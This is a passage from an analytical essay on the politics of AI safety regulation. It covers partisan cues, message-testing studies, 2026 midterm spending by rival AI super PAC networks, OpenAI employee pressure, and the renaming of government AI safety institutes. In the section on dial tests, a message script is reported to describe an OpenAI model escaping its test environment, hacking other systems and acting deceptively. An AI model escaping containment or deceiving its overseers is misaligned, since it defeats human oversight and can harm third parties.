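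*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports a similar result from an experiment. Misinformation made people think vaccines were more harmful, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. A correction reduced that belief only when it came from a politician in the person's own party, and it worked about equally well on members of both parties. If AI safety follows this pattern, a Republican senator could reassure Republican voters about a testing law when a Democrat presenting the same facts could not.

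### Party labels on AI policy

Researchers could measure how a party label affects support for a safety rule by randomly dividing people into two groups. In the invented country of Blues and Greens, one group would read that outside experts must test every frontier model, and the other would read the same sentence with "proposed by Blue leaders" added. If 60% of Greens supported the rule without the label and 45% supported it with the label, the label would have lowered support among Greens by 15 percentage points.

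No published experiment appears to have done this with a rule for frontier models. The closest one comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, nationally and in six states. They asked each person about a hypothetical candidate for Congress, choosing at random whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican and which of three positions the candidate held:

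- **Liability:** AI companies should be legally responsible for harm to children. Trump voters favored Republicans who took this position, and Harris voters favored Democrats who took it.
- **Preemption:** The federal government should limit state regulation of AI. Republican voters were fairly neutral nationally, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were very willing to turn against a candidate who agreed with it.
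- **Faster permits:** The government should speed up approval of power generation for data centers. Republicans were again fairly neutral nationally and more negative in the states that the institute studied closely.

These results show how a candidate's position changes voters' opinion of the candidate. They don't test party cues, which would mean measuring how a party changes voters' opinion of a position. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise taking their answers "with a grain of salt". The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* nevertheless calls rapid AI development with few restraints a political loser for Republicans, which hypothetical votes can't establish.

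A poll can't measure the effect of naming a bill's sponsor if every respondent sees the name. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) told all 747 Democrats it surveyed that a preemption bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress. About 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the bill, but the poll doesn't show how many would have wanted that without seeing Trump's name. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) did vary the party at random, but described that party as using AI deceptively, not as sponsoring a rule.

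Poll trends are consistent with party cues influencing opinion, but they don't prove that the cues caused the trends. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures opinion daily, found that average Republican support for AI development exceeded Democratic support from December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. Its author suggests that people may support a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government.

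### When a chatbot seems to belong to the other party

An experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that a party label can affect an AI company's product. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds of messages.

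Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw no warning. Another read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. One of these two also learned about political donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. The donation information was true for participants of either party, because Altman has given money to Democrats and to Trump's inaugural fund.

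Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the Altman warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced it by 23%. The general warning about bias made no measurable difference, so people seem to have objected to the opposing party more than to bias itself.

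The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans. People who saw the Altman warning also wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more. This fits the loyalty explanation of party cues better than the shortcut explanation, because someone using the label as a shortcut could have ignored what ChatGPT wrote.

The most relevant result for labs may be that the partisan warnings slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots. A lab that becomes associated with one party could lose some customers who support the other, which gives executives a commercial reason to avoid partisan disputes. But the conversations were about economics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same people would reject a safety rule because Altman or a Democratic senator supported it.

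### Which messages persuade people

People in AI safety have mostly asked which danger to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on October 20 and 21, 2025. It found that messages about jobs and children were more effective than messages about existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person therefore saw a typical message about three times, alongside different messages, and the researchers could rank all 18 from the choices.

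Jobs scored higher than children as a topic. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Politicians who want Republican support for labs' tests of such dangers may therefore do better to talk about terrorists than about human extinction.

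The method ranks messages but can't show how much any of them changed opinions, because the study had no comparison group that saw no messages. A winning message may also fail to produce political action. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, summarized in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger showed 1,200 Americans messages about existential risk that appealed to different emotions. Frightening messages increased people's sense of danger and their support for a six-month pause the most. Hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, because they also persuaded people that regulation could work.

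Republicans in Roniger's study saw more risk from AI than Democrats did but supported regulating it less. If that is because they doubt the government's competence, frightening them further might achieve little. Roniger finds it hard to draw firm recommendations from one study.

Stories about individuals may also raise concern about AI more than numbers do. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern before and after reading a story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, and stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones. Because people answered the same questions twice, some of the overall rise could come from them guessing what the researchers hoped to find, but this is less likely to explain the difference between the stories.

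Optimistic messages can move opinion the other way. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidizing the use of AI. A company that opposes safety rules could therefore benefit from advertisements about clean energy, even if they never mention safety.

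### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, as critics claim. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

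The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. In the first experiment, ratings of how capable AI is of causing present harms also rose by 0.18 points, the opposite of what critics feared.

One result does suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people somewhat from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no significant effect on the same question. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

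These findings weaken the claim that ordinary people stop worrying about discrimination when they hear about extinction. They are weaker evidence about Congress, where hearing time is limited. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology but published no results by party, so their experiments can't show whether the headlines brought Republicans and Democrats closer together.

### What people accept from an unnamed speaker

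Toscano and Stone also showed voters five statements by well-known people without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the builders of AI should exercise moral judgment, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI threatens workers and serves a powerful elite. Fewer agreed with Sam Altman's prediction of great benefits from scientific progress (38%), David Sacks's call to remove red tape (35%), or Marc Andreessen's claim that people have a moral duty to develop AI (32%). Almost as many voters disagreed with Andreessen's claim as agreed with it.

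Voters seem more willing to accept a warning about AI, or a call for care, than a celebration of it. But the five statements were about different things, and it is easier to agree that engineers should be moral than to agree about permits for data centers. The Pope's lead is therefore weak evidence of which AI policy voters prefer.

Seeing the names might also have changed the answers. A Democrat might agree with an anonymous attack on a "rich and powerful elite" but reject it after learning that Hawley wrote it. Toscano and Stone could have measured this by showing the names to a second group, which would have brought their survey closer to the missing experiment on party labels.

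In real campaigns, people nearly always know who is speaking. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), criticizes an AI survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, because the survey's stated purpose was to find the language about AI that most increases support for Democrats. ITIF is a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, so it has its own interest in the dispute, but its criticism points to a practical problem. If Democratic candidates all adopt a message because it tests well, Republican voters will start to hear it as a Democratic message, and it may stop working on them.

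### When events change what comes to mind

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An AI accident can therefore change opinion even if nobody uses it to argue for a policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives some evidence of this from online searches. Americans rarely searched for "AI extinction", even after prominent scientists and executives warned of it. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine.

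Searches measure curiosity, not support for a policy, and these followed a story about protecting a child.

The Hugging Face attack was a better example of the dangers that frontier tests look for. Engagious, an opinion research firm, happened to be testing messages at about the time the details became public. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports sessions on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it.

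In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these citations with an account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible.

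Both liberals and conservatives supported the specific policies in the script, which included federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a way to turn off AI in a crisis. In July, they supported these policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

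The dial tests can't show how large the effect was or how common these reactions are among voters. Engagious published no scores or numbers of participants, and it didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. It also made other changes between July and August, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction.

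Even the main change may have happened either because conservatives found the Hugging Face story persuasive or because they were relieved to stop hearing from Musk, Altman and Amodei. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results make the second explanation plausible, since people resisted ChatGPT more when they associated its maker with the other party. To separate the two explanations, Engagious would have had to test one script with both the executives and the story, and another with neither.

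Participants also learned about the attack from a script written to support regulation. Outside the study, they might first hear about it from a politician who blames one careless company, or from a commentator who calls it a hoax. Such statements could matter, since Brulle and his colleagues found that politicians' statements affected public concern about climate change while extreme weather did not. But the parties can also move closer after an event, as the local officials surveyed by Hatz and her colleagues did after ChatGPT's release.

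### How long the effects last

Most message experiments measure opinion minutes after people read a message. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) followed up with some participants about two months later. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, and randomly assigned them to read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy. The optimistic statement promised new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of lost jobs, and the balanced one combined the two.

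The table shows each statement's effect, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Was willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

Two months later, the researchers found no difference between the groups. Only 2,991 people took part in the follow-up, or about 750 per group if they divided evenly. A comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the follow-up would probably have detected a seven-point effect that hadn't faded, but it could have missed one that had shrunk to three points. Trump had also been elected in the meantime, which may have mattered more to people than reading three paragraphs by a fictional politician.

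The effects of party labels may also fade. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,983 American adults talked to a chatbot that researchers had assigned a party and a position. Most of the effects had disappeared after a month. But parties repeat their messages for years, and an experiment lasting a few minutes can't reproduce that. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* attributes the division over vaccines to the cumulative effect of such messages.

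Voters also hear from both sides. The closest available test of this is Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which combined the warning with a promise of benefits. It increased demand for intervention by 4.0 points, about 60% of the effect of the pessimistic statement. But one politician who admits that AI has good and bad effects may seem unusually fair, whereas in a campaign two politicians would attack each other. Engagious also tested an opposing script, and participants found its claims about health, food and the economy weak. An industry campaign with a large budget would presumably produce a better one.

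In a study by Battiston and colleagues, optimistic and balanced statements about AI made people less willing to sign a petition, while a pessimistic statement had no clear effect. Battiston and colleagues argue more broadly that politicizing AI reduces political action, which would count against the pressure view, but their results support only a narrower conclusion. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition but only about 3% did, which is more worrying for campaigners.

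The optimistic and pessimistic statements about AI had the most effect on people who held the opposite view, and they did not polarize people further. The researchers found no significant differences by political ideology. Arguments about AI may therefore be less divisive than the parties that make them, but confirming this would require an experiment that adds party labels to the same arguments.

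A trial registered in 2026 may provide part of the answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) was designed to ask 600 to 800 people to think about their economic group, their cultural group or neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organizations that address different consequences of AI, and give their views on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The trial was due to end on November 1, 2026, and its results are pending. Even with 800 participants, it could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more between the two identity groups' responses. That is more than twice the effect of the Altman warning on people's economic beliefs, so a finding of no difference would not rule out a smaller one.

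## The 2026 elections and the labs' own political spending

Most experiments on AI messages used invented or unnamed politicians. In the 2026 midterms, real candidates campaigned on AI, and people who run the labs paid for some of the advertising. Much of their money went through two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Each backed candidates from both parties. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, but they disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI companies.

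### Two networks with an arm for each party

Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that model as raising a very large sum, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future.

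Each network combines super PACs, which must report their donors, with a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. HR News lists the organizations in Leading the Future, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists those in Public First. The spending and results in this table come from NDTV Profit, which got Public First's total from the group itself.

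| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that replace state AI laws | Stricter rules, with state laws left in force unless Congress passes stronger ones |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt (Republican), Josh Vlasto (Democrat) | Chris Stewart (Republican), Brad Carson (Democrat) |
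| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Public First's platform covers some of the dangers labs test for. When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) listed the group's priorities as transparency about models, export controls on AI chips, a federal framework, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

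### Company money and personal money

OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the contest in different ways, although people often describe it as one company against the other. Anthropic gave company money. OpenAI (2026) stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign.

In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife donated $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to election filings cited by Gizmodo. Early reports that Brockman had given Leading the Future $50 million counted a pledge, half of which he later withdrew. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, gave Leading the Future $50 million, Reuters reports.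 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no plans to put money into the midterms, according to Latent Space's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from PAC, says no plans for midterm donations* (2026).

Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in two equal gifts, in February and July 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the first gift would back candidates, but Anthropic said when it announced the second that the group could not use either gift to influence an election. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, according to Sledge.

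The restriction on Anthropic's gifts may matter less than it appears to. If a group wants to spend $40 million on educating the public and $40 million on elections, a donor who pays for all the education lets the group put more of its other donors' money into elections. Anthropic was also a large donor. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. The second gift would have brought the company's share to as much as 40%.

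It is also unclear how separate OpenAI is from Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, named OpenAI in a text message as one of four entities that funded him, and later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had funded the network. Leamer may have been using OpenAI's name as shorthand for Brockman, but outsiders can't check because his nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors.

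OpenAI's employees also gave money, often to the side that Brockman, the company's president, opposed. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, three sponsors of state AI laws (Inc., 2026). *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes the donations as evidence of a schism within the lab. The employees gave far less than Brockman, but their disagreement could still matter to OpenAI because researchers are harder to replace than donors.

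### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. But a network can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who would have won anyway.

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. If its money changes nothing, an average of 0.97 × 40 + 0.5 × 8 = 42.8 of the 48 would win, or 89%. Leading the Future's total of 41 winners is therefore compatible with its money having had no influence. These odds are invented but plausible, since NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, which one party nearly always wins.

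A network can influence who holds a safe seat by spending before the dominant party's primary, because the winner will usually go to Congress. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* cites a New York Times finding that the two networks had spent $52.6 million on safe seats, many of which had hard-fought primaries. In those races, the primary result is the test of whether the money made a difference, and a win in November adds almost no further evidence.

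Win rates also don't account for how much a network spent on each candidate. Public First spent $15 million, nearly a quarter of its total, on Bores, who lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. His loss was its best-known success, but its win rate excludes that race because the rate counts only candidates the network supported.

The most dramatic figures combine AI money with cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, at a cost of $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, so the result is a poor guide to how the AI networks did.

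Leading the Future lost the main competitive races it spent money on in November. It and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to Miller and colleagues, though NDTV Profit reports just over $4.1 million. Its Republican arm also spent more than $500,000 each on House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, who both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

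Candidates the network backs may also disappoint it after they win. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning. The network may still gain access to such politicians, which is more useful to a group that wants to stop a law than to one that has to get a law through both chambers.

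### The Bores primary

Bores, Leading the Future's first target, was running for Congress in Manhattan and had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models. One of the network's earliest advertisements accused him of wanting "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI, and said this would eliminate jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, backed Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found that claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement Bankman-Fried had once supported.

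Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, spent the $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, bringing the two networks' total for one House primary to about $23 million. Sledge counted a lower total, $21.3 million, in election filings by late October. Bores lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News.

The side that spent almost twice as much lost, so the result is weak evidence that AI money decides elections. It may still have frightened other politicians. A legislator may hesitate to sponsor an AI bill if she suspects that doing so could bring $8 million of hostile advertising into her next primary, even without proof that such spending defeated Bores. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks Leading the Future intended this intimidation.

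Bores's defeat also hurt the winning side by mobilizing supporters of AI safety. Both networks then largely withdrew from contested races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge, whose sources think the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future gives a different reason, though both could be true. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI.

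The Bores race was expensive and bitter, but it was entirely among Democrats. It showed that Democrats disagree about AI regulation, but showed little about how they differ from Republicans.

### Whether AI moved votes in November

Many people attributed the Democratic victory on November 3 to anger about AI. The simplest evidence for this view is NBC's exit poll, in which 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

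NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Climate Power, a group that campaigned on data centers, published a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. But many respondents simply name the party they already support, so an advantage on an issue doesn't show that the issue won any votes.

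Other causes could have produced a similar result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes voters as incensed by the cost of living and the war in Iran. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and Graham lost it in 2026, so the margin moved by more than 18 points. If AI drove only 1% of votes, as Cygnal's survey found, and all of those voters switched parties, the margin would move by two points. Even if AI had driven five times that share in South Carolina and all of those voters had switched, it would account for only about ten points of the change.

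That calculation leaves out voters for whom AI was a lesser reason for their vote, and AI could still have decided a close race. But AI is unlikely to have been the main cause of the largest Democratic gains.

Votes on data centers support the same conclusion. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that, in its exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

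The survey researchers who linked the backlash to Democratic gains also had a reasonable case. The Conversation reports that 48% of data center opponents planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. But Trump praised data centers throughout the campaign, so voters who turned against him for other reasons may also have turned against data centers as a result.

Governor Greg Abbott's defeat in Texas can't show whether a sincere change of position on data centers would have helped him. He stopped promoting them and promised to halt new permits, but the state continued to issue some after his promise, and his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters that the pause existed "in name only". A better test would compare the swing toward Democrats in counties where companies planned data centers with the swing in similar counties where they didn't.

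AI as an issue may have helped Democrats slightly, mainly because of data centers. Safety tests on frontier models played a much smaller part in the campaign. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham, ran on a broad technology program that included protecting children online and removing phones from schools. Rutinel is the clearest exception, since he made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign in Colorado and took a seat from a Republican. Public First spent $600,000 against his opponent. However, Democrats also won in much less favorable places that year.

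### Whether safety gained a party label

The networks supported candidates from both parties. The New York Times calculated that the four major AI super PACs had spent $28 million to support 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million to support 30 Republicans. Leading the Future helped Democrats such as Jared Moskowitz of Florida and Republicans such as Andy Barr of Kentucky. Public First supported Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who wrote a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks.

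Leading the Future came under pressure from both parties to choose a side. The White House was angry that the network had hired Vlasto, who had worked for the Senate's Democratic leader, and a person close to Trump called the decision a "slap in the face". The network's first two advertisements then praised a "Trump Conservative" in Texas and attacked Bores. Popular Information took the advertisements as a sign that the criticism had influenced the network, though it went on to support many Democrats.

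Progressives wanted Democrats to refuse money from Leading the Future (LTF). After Brockman decided against a second donation, Representative Greg Casar wrote that progressives had "worked hard to make LTF as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby. In October, the network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, also said through a spokesman that he would not give again. If other Democrats follow him, the network could become mostly Republican without intending to.

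The campaign therefore linked the AI industry with Republicans more than it linked AI safety with Democrats. Musk's $445 million in donations probably contributed more to that impression than either network. Some Republicans did present regulation as left-wing. In Kansas, a conservative AI group paid for an advertisement warning that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". The group spent only $81,000 on that race, and its candidate lost.

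The results could still make AI safety look like a more Democratic cause in the next Congress. Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, while Rutinel and Wiener, who each wrote one of the strictest state AI laws, will join Congress as Democrats. Public First can keep funding Republicans, but journalists looking for a legislator to explain frontier safety will probably call Rutinel and Wiener first. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, so its supporters need to keep the Republicans who agree with them.

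### What changed inside OpenAI

The best evidence that political exposure affected a lab comes from OpenAI, where employees objected to the company's association with Leading the Future. An employee told Transformer that staff questioned Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026 and pressed the company to explain the relationship. OpenAI published its statement on June 1, which included the sentence "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the statement to congressional offices.

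During the same weeks, OpenAI stopped supporting an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger bill. Its support for the first bill had disappointed some employees. Transformer places their disappointment and the change close together but doesn't show that the employees caused the change. OpenAI may also have concluded that the first bill couldn't pass.

In September, Brockman wrote to staff that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, and that he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time". They had been expected to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit reports that the decision came amid massive pushback from employees after the Bores race. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes leaked internal messages about the dispute. According to a summary in the Emirati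 newspaper Emarat Al Youm, employees had warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive staff to Anthropic.

This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because Brockman gave his own explanation to colleagues in a message not meant for the public. The threat to leave was also credible, since a frontier lab depends on a small number of researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire. But OpenAI had other troubles that summer, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and these may have made its leaders more anxious to avoid another quarrel. The network also kept the first $25 million.

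The employees changed where an executive's personal money went, and they may have changed the company's lobbying. Neither change required OpenAI to test a model differently, delay a release or spend more on safety research. The employees also objected mainly because the network opposed regulation, and they might have objected just as strongly if all its candidates had been Democrats.

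## Government pressure on the labs

OpenAI's employees had influence because the company could not easily replace them. The federal government has stronger tools. Between 2025 and late 2026, the Trump administration tested models, decided which ones to buy, restricted who could use them and tried to override state laws. Most of its safety requests to labs were voluntary. Its binding demands mostly concerned what a model may say, who may use it and for what purpose.

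### The institute that tests models

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute after its 2023 executive order on AI. It placed the institute in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI (NIST, 2024). The institute had no power to compel labs to act, but OpenAI and Anthropic let it test their models under voluntary 2024 agreements.

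The Trump administration began by changing the institute's vocabulary. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, the institute issued new instructions to its outside scientific partners in March 2025 that omitted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected. It also asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" and no longer mentioned tools for labeling synthetic content. In June, the institute became CAISI, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". A year later, NIST removed "safety" from the name of a related consortium, explaining that the group now had broader goals, including AI adoption, The National (2026) reported.

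The government changed the names of its AI safety bodies more than it changed their testing. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported in 2025 that the renamed center's main role appeared to be much the same. In May 2026 the center was still testing models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The renamed consortium was also restarting its group on chemical and biological security, according to NIST. The work the government dropped was mainly on fairness and misinformation, the parts of "safety" that many conservatives associated with censorship.

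CAISI's cooperation with labs grew in May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. The announcement didn't list the changed terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the revised agreements let the government test more thoroughly.

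Meanwhile, the center lost leaders and stopped publishing results. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up his shares in the company to take the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says people attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. A political quarrel with Anthropic therefore seems to have deprived the government of an expert who was going to test every lab's models.

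His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the new testing agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. By November, the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the head of NIST was also its acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it money and attention.

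The center also has a very small budget. Congress allocates it $10 million a year, and a loan brought its funds for 2026 to about $15 million. Comparisons by ABC News and Transformer imply that the British institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. But Congress also provided only about $10 million in 2024, when Biden was president, so the change of party doesn't explain the center's low funding.

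Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have raised problems privately, but it couldn't draw public attention to them after the administration stopped its reports.

### Britain's institute also dropped "safety"

In February 2025, four months before the US renamed its own institute, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported the institute's announcement that it would no longer focus on bias or on disinformation spread with AI. The change came under a Labour government, though a Conservative government had founded the institute.

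Both governments therefore narrowed their institutes' work in similar ways and replaced the word "safety" in the institutes' names, because it had become politically awkward. Afterwards, the British institute kept a technical staff more than three times the size of CAISI's and continued to find vulnerabilities that labs listed in their system cards. It also has better connections within government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

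Britain's experience suggests that removing "safety" from an agency's name needn't weaken its tests. Money, stable leadership and permission to publish probably matter more. The comparison is imperfect, because the British institute was much larger before either renaming, but it gives some reason to doubt that a lab or agency that stops talking about safety has also stopped working on it.

### The order against "woke AI"

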